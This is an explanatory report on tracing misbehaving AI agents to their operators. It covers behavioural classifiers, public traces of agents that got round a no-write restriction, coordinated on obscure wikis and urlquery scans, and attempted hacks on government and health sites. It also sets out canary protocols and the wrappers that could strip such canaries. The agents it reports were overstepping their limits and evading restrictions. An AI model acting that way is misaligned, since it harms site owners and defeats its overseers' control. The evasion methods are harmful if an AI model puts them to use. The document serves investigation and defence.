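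Random delays between actions made identification much harder, but the classifier largely recovered after the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. Altering an agent can therefore defeat a classifier trained before the change without removing the differences between models.

The score also fell as the number of candidates grew. On one of the Wikipedia task sets, it was 0.97 with two models and 0.78 with all 14, and a real investigator would have many more to consider. The classifier was also not very good at detecting models that were new to it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.6 for most models. But for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest to identify when known, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets.

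Identifying a model also takes a fairly long visit. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, such as clicks and keystrokes, and reached 0.72 after 100. Even a correct identification may not lead to a vendor, because an operator could run the model on their own machines, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did with nine of the 14 models.

### Why a 99% accurate test can be mostly wrong

None of these experiments was designed to identify an operator. Suppose somebody developed a test that recognised one operator's agent from its behaviour, and that it flagged 99% of that agent's sessions and only 1% of everyone else's.

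An investigator runs it on 100,000 sessions, of which the agent was responsible for 100. The test finds 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 sessions. Of the 1,098 matches, only 99 are correct, or 9%. In general, the share of matches that are correct is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of sessions that really belong to the target, s is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags.

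The same accuracy is much more useful when the target is common. According to Cloudflare figures cited by Wang and colleagues, AI bots of all kinds accounted for 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025. If a test for AI bots were equally accurate, about 90% of its matches would be right:

| What the test looks for | Sessions | Correct matches | False matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI bot | 10,000, of which 870 are AI bots | 861 | 91 | 90% |
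| One operator's agent | 100,000, of which 100 are the agent's | 99 | 999 | 9% |

Small experiments cannot establish that a test is this accurate. Kang and colleagues' classifier made no behavioural errors with 30 people, but a classifier that wrongly flags almost 10% of people could produce the same result. At a 10% false-alarm rate, about half of the matches in the table's first row would be wrong.

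As with matches between vendor accounts, a second test adds little if it isn't independent of the first. Typing speed and pauses between requests, for example, both come from the same software.

Narrowing the search first works better. If server records or payments have reduced the possibilities to ten equally likely operators, one of whom is responsible, the formula gives a 92% chance that a match is correct. This assumes that each of the other nine has only a 1% chance of matching, which would be wrong if they used the same agent software.

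## Can outsiders identify an operator from public traces?

Behavioural tests work best once other evidence has narrowed the possible operators to a few. Public records can sometimes narrow the list that far without help from a vendor or hosting company. In September 2026, four researchers followed public records from a nearly abandoned wiki to OpenAI, which confirmed the link a day later. Operators seldom confirm an outsider's attribution, so this case is a good test of how well public traces can identify an operator.

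### How researchers found the agents' posts

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on their site, collusion.wiki, on 4 September. They had started looking for signs of runaway agents elsewhere after other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* how they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to write on. Its suggestions included early wikis, and the researchers found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a group of these.

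Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. This made the search much easier, because almost any new edit was suspicious. On a busy wiki, the researchers would have had to separate the agents' posts from thousands of ordinary ones.

The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. According to the researchers, the agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it. They got round the restriction and used DseWiki to share answers and ways of evading other limits. The first successful post there dates from 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, and Willison counts about 13,000 edits over the following week. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

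The researchers could read what the agents posted, but not the reasoning behind it, which only OpenAI had. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

### Four signs that pointed to OpenAI

The agents' names were the most obvious sign of who ran them. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they used 3,700 different names over six weeks, and tbreak reports that about half suggested a connection with OpenAI. But DseWiki let visitors choose any name, and some agents impersonated the site's moderators. If the agents had nothing to do with OpenAI, the names could have come from a prankster, or from another company's model that had learned to use them from text written by ChatGPT. A prankster seems unlikely, because few people would write thousands of posts on a wiki with almost no readers and then never draw attention to them.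 It is harder to rule out another company's model from the names alone.

Network addresses are harder to fake than names. In public server logs, much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, including a reported 98.5% of the edits. The agents also used addresses at Amazon and the hosting company DigitalOcean, as well as the Tor network, which hides where its users connect from.

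The 98.5% share doesn't establish that OpenAI ran the bot, because Azure has many customers and another customer's bot could have left the same log. If a quarter of all comparable bots ran on Azure, finding this one there would multiply the odds that OpenAI ran it by at most four. Thousands of edits from Azure wouldn't each multiply the odds again, because one operator's machines normally all run in the same place.

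The log also contained visits from addresses that the researchers linked to OpenAI. The first came on 21 June. On 26 June visits came from 33 such addresses, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI. AI companies collect pages from all over the web, so an occasional visit would mean little, but this many visitors to a dormant wiki on one day suggest that somebody at the company had circulated the link. Staff might have circulated a link to any wiki full of posts by self-described OpenAI agents, though, whoever was running them. The visits are good evidence that OpenAI knew about the posts, but only moderate evidence that the agents were its own.

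The edits stopped the day after the first visit. The agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days, so this wasn't just a quiet spell. The task might have reached its planned end, but if it had been due to finish within the next 60 days, with each day equally likely, the chance of it finishing on the day of the first visit or the day after would have been 2/60, or about 3%. The wiki's administrator, who was already deleting pages, might also have found a way to block the agents, but then the same agents would probably have carried on elsewhere.

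All four signs would look much the same if an OpenAI customer had run the agents. The model might still have used OpenAI's name, and the customer might have rented servers from Azure. OpenAI's abuse team could have inspected the wiki and closed the account. The signs are therefore better evidence that OpenAI supplied the model than that it operated the agents.

Von Arx's team concluded that these were internal agents. Details in the posts about the agents' restricted environment supported this conclusion, and Willison takes those details to describe web traffic passing through a system OpenAI controlled. Outsiders could judge whether the details were plausible, but only OpenAI could check them against its own network.

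### OpenAI's confirmation

OpenAI would not say at first whether the agents belonged to it, and a spokesperson said the company had not been able to review the findings before publication (TechCrunch, *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet*, 2026). On the same day, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks.

On 5 September OpenAI said that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). This is strong evidence, because OpenAI had the internal records and little reason to accept blame for somebody else's agents, and it settles who operated the agents on the German wiki. On the attribution ladder, the researchers had reached the organisation but had not identified a session, an account or a person.

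The researchers also had some luck. The agents displayed OpenAI's name, and people at OpenAI visited the wiki, which had a public visitor log. If the agents had used neutral names and nobody at OpenAI had visited, the researchers would have had only Azure addresses and an unexplained stop in the agents' activity. This one success is therefore poor evidence that outsiders could identify an operator who was trying to hide.

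OpenAI also promised a framework for disclosing similar incidents. The EU code it had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). OpenAI published the first six reports under the framework on 17 September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders can compare unexplained traces with these known cases.

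### Volunteers follow the names and phrases

Within hours of the first report, other people were finding more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a Discord group that had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were just a few posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

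In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the work of six investigators or groups. Many matched text from the German wiki with identical text posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others compared usernames or looked for the same obscure research questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. Some also traced activity to Azure addresses.

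These matches vary in strength. A long random string that appears on two sites in the same week almost certainly has a common source. A name such as "ResearchHelperY", which one of the agents used, is weaker evidence because another model could easily generate a similar one. A shared research question is weaker still if it comes from a public test that anyone can run. Several weak matches on one site can together be good evidence of a common source, unless they all come from the same widely available software or test.

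Many of the sites were old and obscure, including the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a hobbyist site about text editing software. Between May and July, agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Nolan. Text-sharing sites held more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer task. Public statistics at Vanderbilt University recorded other requests, including those that used exposed keys for FBI data.

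OpenAI was slower to confirm these other sites, and Axios reported on 10 September that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki. OpenAI told Reuters that it was conducting a wider review and had found nothing else as serious or extensive as the Hugging Face attack. This does not establish whether its agents wrote the posts on any particular site. Confirming one cluster makes it more likely that a closely matching trace has the same operator, but investigators still need evidence linking each new site to the cluster.

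### Why the counts differ

News reports soon gave several figures for the size of the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, there were more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. midian182, in *Researchers uncovered AI agents that hijacked a German wiki*, gives 14,666 edits across 4,584 pages for the dataset that the researchers published. These figures seem to measure overlapping but different things:

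| Figure | Source | What it most likely covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts | collusion.wiki | Agents' posts on all the wikis in the original investigation |
| More than 15,000 edits | The Next Web, citing Reuters | DseWiki |
| 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages | midian182 | The published dataset, after the researchers had selected the agents' posts |
| About 13,000 edits | Willison | The busiest week, from 16 June |
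| 3,700 names | *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* | Names on DseWiki, which may be more or fewer than the number of agents |

Adding these figures together would count many edits several times. The figures also do not show how many agents took part, since an agent could use several names or share one with other agents.

The number of websites depends on how people count and what evidence they accept. Nolan reported at least 12 additional sites on 9 September. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18, and Von Arx's group had credible reports of 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. Investigators might count these as six sites or as one hosting service. Von Arx warned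 that all the totals were incomplete.

Dates and locations also became less reliable as other people retold the story. According to collusion.wiki, the first attempted edit was on a public test wiki on 11 May. Willison places that day's edits on the practice page of a different wiki, while tbreak describes attempts on a group of German-language wikis. Two AI-generated entries in the OECD's incident database contain larger errors. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. An investigator who relied on either date would search the wrong year of server logs. Incident databases are useful for finding cases, but the times should come from the original edit history.

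### Transluce's search of 30,000 web scans

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, extended the search beyond wikis to urlquery.net, a security service that opens submitted web addresses in its own browser and reports what happens. Agents had used the service to reach information they could not get directly. On 23 September, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) published about 30,000 scans, dating from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from agents.

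When an agent opens a website through urlquery, the website's owner has a harder time tracing it, because the server log records the network address of urlquery's browser instead of the agent's. But if the scan was public, the owner can look up the report and see what the browser was asked to open, which is evidence of the agent's task.

Cable and colleagues found three cases in which agents had tried to exploit security weaknesses after failing to get data by ordinary means. The tasks themselves had nothing to do with hacking. The researchers linked two of the cases to the agents on the German wiki:

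| Target | Date in 2026 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | None |
| Data USA, a site that presents US public statistics | 28 May | The wiki agents |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | The wiki agents |

They based both links on shared targets, tactics and timing. In the Australian case, an agent calling itself ResearchHelperY posted on the wiki on 21 June, asking for exact prescription figures from the Australian institute and for the technical names needed to request them. The hacking attempts on the institute took place that day and the day before. An unrelated agent could have wanted Australian prescription figures in the same week, but that would be quite a coincidence. In the Data USA case, several wiki pages had "DataUSA" in their titles, and the attempt on the site came four days after the agents' first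 successful post on DseWiki.

Tactics are the weakest of the three links because many agents will try something more aggressive when a website refuses a request. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a report that models from three other developers, MiniMax, GLM and Grok, tried to get past bot checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency site during public benchmark runs, though the report did not establish that any of them succeeded. A similar attempt on another website would therefore be weak evidence of whose agent was responsible.

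The New Mexico attempt happened in the same period as the other two and resembled them. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that agents started looking for weaknesses after they failed to download a file from the library. Cable and colleagues still did not attribute the attempt to OpenAI, which seems right if the link rested mainly on behaviour and approximate dates. The case can stay in a cluster with no named operator until somebody finds a more distinctive connection.

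The scans also help explain why the wiki posts stopped. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same technique as the wiki agents and sought many of the same data sources. The scans and the wiki activity collapsed on the same day. An administrator who blocked agents from DseWiki could not have stopped the scans, but a shared task ending, or the operator shutting the agents down, would explain both.

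Cable and colleagues traced this technique back to 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate ways to get them. They are less confident about scans from November 2025, which sought theme park figures and Thai government data. Those requests came in bursts and involved sources that also appear in the later activity, but used simpler methods. A person with a script, or another company's agent, could have left similar records.

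The difference in confidence affects how one explains the behaviour. If the same developer's agents made both sets of requests, they may have learned the workarounds over several rounds of training, which the researchers consider consistent with their evidence. If the November requests came from someone else, there may have been no such progression.

Overlapping dates are even weaker evidence without a shared target or technique. The researchers' timeline also includes a hack of RubyGems, the public library of packages for the Ruby programming language, from 5 May to 18 June. The hack began six days before the first attempted wiki edit and ended four days before the main wiki activity did. The overlap is a good reason to compare the two cases, but many unrelated programs were also active during those weeks. A package account that reused a distinctive wiki name, or a file containing one of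 the agents' random strings, would be much better evidence of a link.

### Requests preserved by a Portuguese web archive

A week later, Transluce published further evidence from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese archive that saves copies of web pages when users request them. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had used this feature to send requests to government sites, including more than 200,000 to a US Department of Education website on 17 June alone. One of those requests included a basic, failed attempt at SQL injection, an attack that tries to insert commands into a database query.

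The archive had saved the full address of each request, so the researchers could work out what question the agents were trying to answer. Codes in the addresses stood for the 2017–2018 school year, victims of race-based bullying and four southern states. These codes matched a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public set of difficult web-search questions. The question was which of those states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to reported victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

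Questions from a public test are excellent evidence of the agents' task but poor evidence of who ran them, because anyone can download the test and run any model on it. A question that existed only inside one company would be much more useful for attribution, though outsiders might not recognise it.

More than 10,000 of the requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI. Of those, 99.6% used codes that matched the bullying question. The digits in one published example appear to be a Unix timestamp, which counts seconds from the start of 1970. They correspond to 08:03:28 on 17 June, 17 seconds before the time the archive recorded, so a program probably generated the tag when it made the request.

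That makes it unlikely that somebody added the tag later to mislead investigators. It does not explain why the program used the letters "oai", which can also stand for the Open Archives Initiative, a developer of digital library standards. That group has no obvious connection with school bullying, however. Like the names on the wiki, the tag is a label that the sender chose, so it is more convincing alongside the timing and the use of Arquivo.pt than alone.

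Cable and colleagues were more cautious about 899 requests that agents made to Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. The agents were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of the requests contained attempted attacks. The researchers did not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI, although the tactics and dates were consistent with activity they had attributed to the company.

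Later entries on Transluce's list are also cautious about attribution. In October, volunteers described searches of historical newspapers through urlquery, and a separate attempt to answer a question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. Both summaries read "Model and operator unknown", although the volunteers by then knew a good deal about how OpenAI's agents had behaved and could easily have attributed every similar trace to them.

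### What a 48-hour review could establish

The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours over a weekend reviewing the public evidence. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 October, reports attempts to reach exposed configuration files, as well as evidence of probing at several more organisations, including the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Agents had also reached staging sites, which developers use to test changes before publishing them. Some requests returned data, but as far as the team knew, all of it was already public.

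The review shows how much a small team can learn quickly without privileged access. It is less useful as a check on the attribution to OpenAI, because the team set out to investigate reported OpenAI activity and used many of the same records as the earlier researchers. If two teams read the same scan the same way, a simple misreading is less likely, but the scan is still only one piece of evidence.

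Majid and colleagues also found that records were erased or inaccessible for some of the agents' methods, so they could not rule out access to sensitive data. Transluce gave a similar warning about private scans, although it found no evidence that the three hacking attempts succeeded.

The Australian case had already given good reason for such caution. On 24 September, a week before the review appeared, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that agents had hacked the health statistics agency's website. According to Deutscher, they downloaded nonpublic statistics but obtained no patient data. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been involved with several Australian government websites. These accounts support Transluce's attribution, but they also show that the public records did not fully cover what the agents had obtained.

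### How public evidence disappears or becomes unreliable

Part of the wiki evidence was already gone when Von Arx's team began looking. DseWiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, and Fractal, another affected wiki, keeps those of more than 100. Shorter messages could be lost when a moderator deleted the page. The researchers rebuilt many deleted pages from the edit history but could not recover them all.

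According to Leitner, DseWiki's operator spent hours removing the posts as spam and could hardly have known that they would become evidence. One agent posted a warning that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, and agents made backups with titles beginning "ZZZ" so that the copies would last longer. These backups may have helped the researchers recover text that would otherwise have been lost.

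A website owner who finds strange posts can avoid this problem by exporting the edit history and server log before deleting anything. Screenshots are less useful because they omit most addresses, exact times and earlier versions. Saving a page in an outside archive creates a copy that the owner cannot later alter, but that copy may include passwords or personal information. Von Arx's team removed personal details from their public dataset for this reason.

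Publicity, by contrast, creates too much evidence. Once the report appeared, anyone could copy an agent's name and the phrases it often used into a new post. A fake added to an obscure wiki the next day might look just like a real trace. Even honest volunteers could contaminate the record by repeating an old scan to see what it did, or by sending their own agents to search the affected sites.

A reliable date is the best protection against imitation. A post that a server recorded in June cannot be an imitation of a report published in September. Someone could have copied it from the wiki, which was public all along, but few people knew about the wiki then. Posts made after 4 September need stronger evidence, such as a vendor's record of the session. So do later visits from OpenAI addresses, since employees had an obvious reason to look at the wiki once it was in the news.

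This makes the latest urlquery scans harder to interpret than those from spring. Transluce found similar activity as recently as 16 September and thought agents might still be using the service to get round restrictions. But the wiki data had been public for 12 days by then, so some scans could have come from people testing what they had read. The content of the scans might help separate the two, because a long series of requests about one obscure statistic looks more like an agent at work than a single copy of an old request does.

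Early copies can reveal later additions. Willison converted the researchers' data into a searchable database on the day of publication, so anyone can compare a suspicious page with that version. However, the data contained only posts that the researchers believed came from agents, and moderators' deletions of those posts. An outsider would need the original wiki history to check whether the researchers had missed posts or mistaken a person's edits for an agent's.

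### Which public sources are worth watching?

The most useful sources record an exact time and the full content of a request, and keep both after the agent has gone. No single source gives a complete account:

| Source | What it can record | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Edit histories of old wikis | Text, chosen name, time, sometimes the network address | Short edits, deleted pages |
| Public server logs and visitor statistics | Pages requested, times or totals, sometimes visitors' addresses | Older entries, the purpose of a visit |
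| Link shorteners with public statistics | The destination and number of visits | Who made the visits |
| Text-sharing sites | Messages and posting times | Expired or private messages |
| Urlquery and similar scanners | The address opened, page title, screenshot, other addresses contacted | Private scans, the agent's own network address |
| Arquivo.pt and other web archives | The requested address, the time, a copy of the response | Pages that nobody asked to save, the person behind a request |
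| Public software libraries | Package files, publishing account, upload time | The legal identity behind the account |

Old wikis are especially worth searching because they have few genuine visitors. A sudden burst of edits on a site that normally gets two a year is easy to detect, even without knowing which names or phrases to look for. Scanners and archives have far more ordinary traffic, so investigators need a narrower target there, such as repeated requests for one obscure statistic or a rare string that has already appeared on a wiki.

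Website owners can also search these services for their own domains. If the camping shop's log had shown visits from a web archive rather than from the developer's server, the archive's public copies might have shown that someone was checking tent prices every hour. The copies would not have named the developer or the retailer, but the shop could have sent the exact times and web addresses to the archive's staff, who might still have a record of the computer that submitted those addresses.

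## Can an investigator plant a marker that identifies the account?

Public traces depend on what an agent happens to leave behind, but an investigator can also put distinctive text where the agent will read it. If the agent's program passes that text to a hosted model, the vendor's log will contain a copy alongside the customer's account. Security staff call such bait a canary and have long planted fake files and passwords that alert them when an intruder uses one. Chocron and colleagues propose using canaries to close the observability gap.

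### How the protocol works

Victims don't contact the vendor themselves. They report the agent to an authority, which then works with the vendor:

1. The authority chooses one or more canaries, places them in something the agent will read, and records when the agent reads them.
2. It asks vendors to search for the canaries. It may have to ask several, because it may not know which of them hosts the model.
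3. Each vendor searches only the sessions that were active around the recorded time.
4. A vendor that finds several matches ranks them by how well they fit. After a review, it either deals with the operator itself, for example by sending a warning, or gives the account details to the authority.

In the camping example, the rival shop could show a made-up product code, such as TENT-7Q4K2291, only to the network address that was flooding it. If the program passed that page to the model, the code would appear in one of the retailer's sessions. The vendor could then find the retailer's account, but not the developer who was using the key. However, most of that night's requests were automatic retries that never reached the model, and the code would not be delivered if the page failed to load. The shop would do better to plant the code during one of the monitor's normal hourly visits.

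Investigators who start after the agent has acted may not need to plant a marker. Chocron and colleagues also accept as a canary any passage from the agent's input that is long enough to be unique within the search window. For example, what Scott Shambaugh wrote when he rejected code from the agent MJ Rathbun might have worked, since the agent evidently reacted to it. The agent's operator switched between several companies' models, so an authority might have had to ask all of those companies to search for the passage.

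### Lexical and semantic canaries

A lexical canary is an exact string that the vendor can find with a text search. It can be random, or it can fit the conversation. For example, someone on the phone with a scam agent might mention "the Meridian-47 onboarding", a project that doesn't exist.

A semantic canary is a feature of the text's meaning, style or structure, so the vendor needs a classifier to find it. In one example from the paper, a prospective gym customer keeps adding asides in brackets while chatting with the gym's sales agent. The canary is this habit, whatever the wording of the asides. On a web page, the canary could be a sense of urgency created by a countdown and a low-stock warning.

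Lexical canaries, which are exact strings, are easier to find than planted habits and almost never match by accident. However, an operator who expects them can add a wrapper, a program that rewrites incoming text before the model sees it. This may destroy an exact string but leave a habit recognisable.

The most robust canaries are part of something the agent needs, such as a filename. An agent exploring a hacked server has to see filenames to open the files, so a wrapper that deleted every filename would also stop the agent from working.

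### Getting the agent to read it

Direct injection is possible when the agent accepts messages, as a chatbot or a scam caller does. The authority writes to it and notes the time. With indirect injection, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and place the canary there, with a trigger that records when something reads it. This is easy for a price monitor that returns to one page every hour, and fairly easy for an agent working through a company's staff list. It is much harder if the authority knows only that the agent attacks hospitals.

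A badly placed canary lowers the chance of finding the agent but doesn't create a false match. If no agent reads the string, it won't appear in any session, and the authority will have no reading time from which to set a time window to search.

A bigger risk is that the wrong agent reads the marker. A customer's shopping assistant might open the same marked page as the price monitor. The vendor would then correctly report that the customer's account had read the page, and the authority would wrongly conclude that the customer had done the harm. A website can reduce this risk by giving each visitor a different code, but a person posting on a public forum cannot.

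Attacking agents do seem to find planted bait. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that agents using a range of open and commercial models triggered its decoys, called canaries, 100% of the time. Thinkst sells such decoys and ran the tests on its own practice networks, so the rate could be lower on a real network with far more to explore. Its decoy service also asks the agent questions, including which systems it plans to attack next and what its machine's SSH key fingerprint is. The fingerprint identifies the key a server uses for SSH, a common system for logging in to servers. An agent could make up its answer, but a fingerprint that matched a known server would be a good lead even if the operator hosted the model and no vendor had a log.

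Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully test indirect injection. Their web experiments used pages the investigator already controlled, so the investigator did not have to predict the agent's next move.

### How many matches are enough?

A random string of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, so one match is enough to identify the account. Writing habits need a stricter rule because they also appear in unrelated sessions. The investigator lists n suitable habits, secretly picks k of them at random, and plants those. The vendor counts a session as a match if it contains at least m of the k planted habits.

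If each property appears in an unrelated session with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a false match is

Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = m to i = k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i properties out of k. Suppose p is 10%, and the rule requires three of five. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.0081. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to 0.00856, which means about 86 false matches in 10,000 sessions.

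The same formula gives the chance of finding the right session, with p replaced by the share of planted properties that the vendor detects:

| Rule | False matches in 10,000 sessions | False matches in 1,000,000 | Right session found, if the vendor detects 90% of properties | Right session found, if it detects 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 86 | 8,560 | 99% | 68% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03 | 3 | 95% | 23% |

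Planting more properties and requiring more matches almost eliminates false matches, with little downside as long as detection stays reliable. If a wrapper reduces the detection rate to 60%, the stricter rule misses the right session most of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the properties are independent, but writing habits often aren't. The paper's list of habits includes citing authorities, giving very precise figures, defining terms and inserting Latin phrases. A lawyer's agent might read text with all of these every day. If one session in 1,000 contained all nine planted habits, 10,000 sessions would produce ten false matches instead of 0.03.

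### Why removing canaries should be costly

The operator may know all n properties on the investigator's list, but not which k of them the investigator has planted. Chocron and colleagues calculate the operator's chance of escaping detection by removing r properties from everything the agent reads. To escape, the operator must remove at least k − m + 1 of the planted properties.

In one of the paper's examples, the list has 50 properties, and the investigator plants 25 and needs 18 to survive. An operator who removes eight at random escapes only if all eight were planted, which has a probability of about 0.2% (the paper's approximation gives 0.38%). Another example contains an error. The operator removes 20 properties, and only five of the 25 planted ones have to survive. At least five always will, so the operator cannot escape, but the paper gives a 0.25% chance of escape.

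These figures depend heavily on how many properties the operator is willing to remove. If the operator in the first example removed 16 properties instead of eight, the chance of escaping would rise from 0.2% to 62%. The protocol therefore relies mainly on removal damaging the agent's work, because the secret choice alone cannot guarantee protection.

That damage is easy to believe for filenames but less obvious for the gym customer's bracketed asides, because the sales agent can recommend a membership without them. Chocron and colleagues argue that a scam agent needs to follow its victim's mood and manner to keep up a rapport, which is plausible for anger or sadness but not for Latin phrases. An attack prompt in their appendices instructs a model to replace each habit it detects with a different one while preserving the message's meaning. If a wrapper can do this well, the operator loses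 very little by removing the marker.

### Tests on conversations

For the conversation tests, the researchers used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small openly published model, to write chats and forum threads covering 21 harmless scenarios, such as customer support, and 21 malicious ones, such as scams and harassment. They also used it to insert the canaries and as the wrapper that paraphrased them. The semantic detector was a classifier trained on the same model's internal activity.

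In unaltered messages, the search found almost every exact string, with almost no false matches. After paraphrasing, it found only about 20%, even though the wrapper had instructions to leave reference codes alone. An appendix gives a survival rate of around 60%, with no explanation for the difference.

Semantic canaries did much better. With 20 habits planted in each chat and seven required for a match, the vendor would have found nearly all the right sessions, and still over 97% of them after paraphrasing. About 1% of unrelated sessions also matched.

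As with the behavioural tests, a 1% false-match rate is high when only one session is the right one. If the search window contains 10,000 sessions, about 100 unrelated ones would match. Ranking the sessions would help if the right one were usually near the top, but an investigator can't tell whether it is from the detection and false-match rates.

The chats were also rather artificial. Each had only six messages from the investigator, who had to fit more than three planted habits into the average message, which might make an attentive operator suspicious. Using one model to write, mark, paraphrase and classify the text may also have made detection easier, because the model probably expresses a given habit in much the same way each time. Chocron and colleagues say that future work should test combinations of different models.

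Forum threads were harder because their 40 posts gave more chances for accidental matches. To bring false matches down to about 1%, the researchers had to require 13 of the 20 habits, and detection fell to about 73%. This is also good evidence against treating the habits as independent. The researchers had set the detector to find each habit by mistake in only 1% of threads, so if those mistakes were independent, 13 in one thread would essentially never happen. Either the habits occur together, or the detector made many more mistakes on new threads than intended.

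### Tests on web pages

An agent that reads web pages may lose a canary even if its operator isn't trying to hide. Many programs remove menus, hidden fields and other clutter before they send a page to the model. The researchers planted lexical canaries in 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and processed them in seven common ways. These were some of the survival rates:

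| Canary | Original HTML | Cleaned HTML | Converted to Markdown | Extracted by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented book number (ISBN) in the text | 100% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| Invented product number in the text | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 68.7% |
| Unusual filename | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| Build number in the page's metadata | 100% | 0% | 13.9% | 11.6% |
| Code in a hidden form field | 100% | 0% | 14.1% | 1.5% |

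An investigator who doesn't know how the agent prepares pages should therefore put the canary in the visible text. In Chocron and colleagues' results, 10 of the 12 visible canaries survived language-model extraction at least 60% of the time, though they slightly overstate this by writing that every one did.

To test semantic canaries, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote pages to include five properties of layout or content. When a match required three of the five properties, a classifier found nearly every marked page, and 82% of them after a wrapper rewrote the pages again. Requiring four properties reduced the 82% to 52%. None of about 7,000 unmarked pages matched two or more properties. That is much better than the chat result, but a sample this small could produce no errors even if the true error rate were 0.04%, which would mean 400 false matches in a million sessions.

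False matches also accumulate over a session, because an agent reads many pages. Suppose the classifier wrongly finds each property on 1% of pages, and an innocent agent reads 50 pages. The chance that the classifier finds a given property at least once in the session is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the five properties are independent, roughly 31% of such sessions would match at least three of them. The vendor can largely avoid this by checking only the text that entered each session around the recorded time. It has to distinguish that text from older text, because agents usually resend their earlier history with each request.

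### Tests on hacking agents

The third set of experiments is the most informative because the agent had a task it could fail. The researchers built 15 small websites with deliberate security flaws and asked an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", on each. Nine were easy, five medium and one hard. A wrapper that knew about the canaries tried to remove them from everything the agent received.

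The agent found the flag in 23 of 45 runs (51%) without the wrapper, but in only four (9%) with it. Many canaries survived, including 77% of those in filenames and 70% of those in the visible text. Canaries in hidden form fields were easier to remove, and only half survived.

This is good evidence that clumsy removal can ruin an agent's work, but weaker evidence that removal must do so, because the wrapper may have damaged pages in ways that a more capable one would avoid. A stronger agent might also cope better with missing details, and operators who pay for a hosted model presumably want something more capable than a nine-billion-parameter model they could run at home.

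The agent's success rate fell less when the researchers planted semantic canaries and the wrapper paraphrased the pages. With five canaries per site, it fell from 42% to 31%, a difference of about five runs out of 45 that could be due to chance. The vendor could still detect at least two of the five canaries in over 90% of the paraphrased runs, with very few false matches.

The classifier could detect at least one planted property in every run, partly because the researchers had discarded any marked page on which it could not recognise any. A real investigator could run the same check before planting a page, but would need access to the vendor's classifier or a similar one.

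### The cost of searching

Chocron and colleagues timed lexical searches on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching for tokens, the numbered fragments of words that models process, was about twice as fast as searching for characters. These results support their argument that a vendor can feasibly search a short window. But they say the problem in practice involves millions of simultaneous sessions, far more than they tested.

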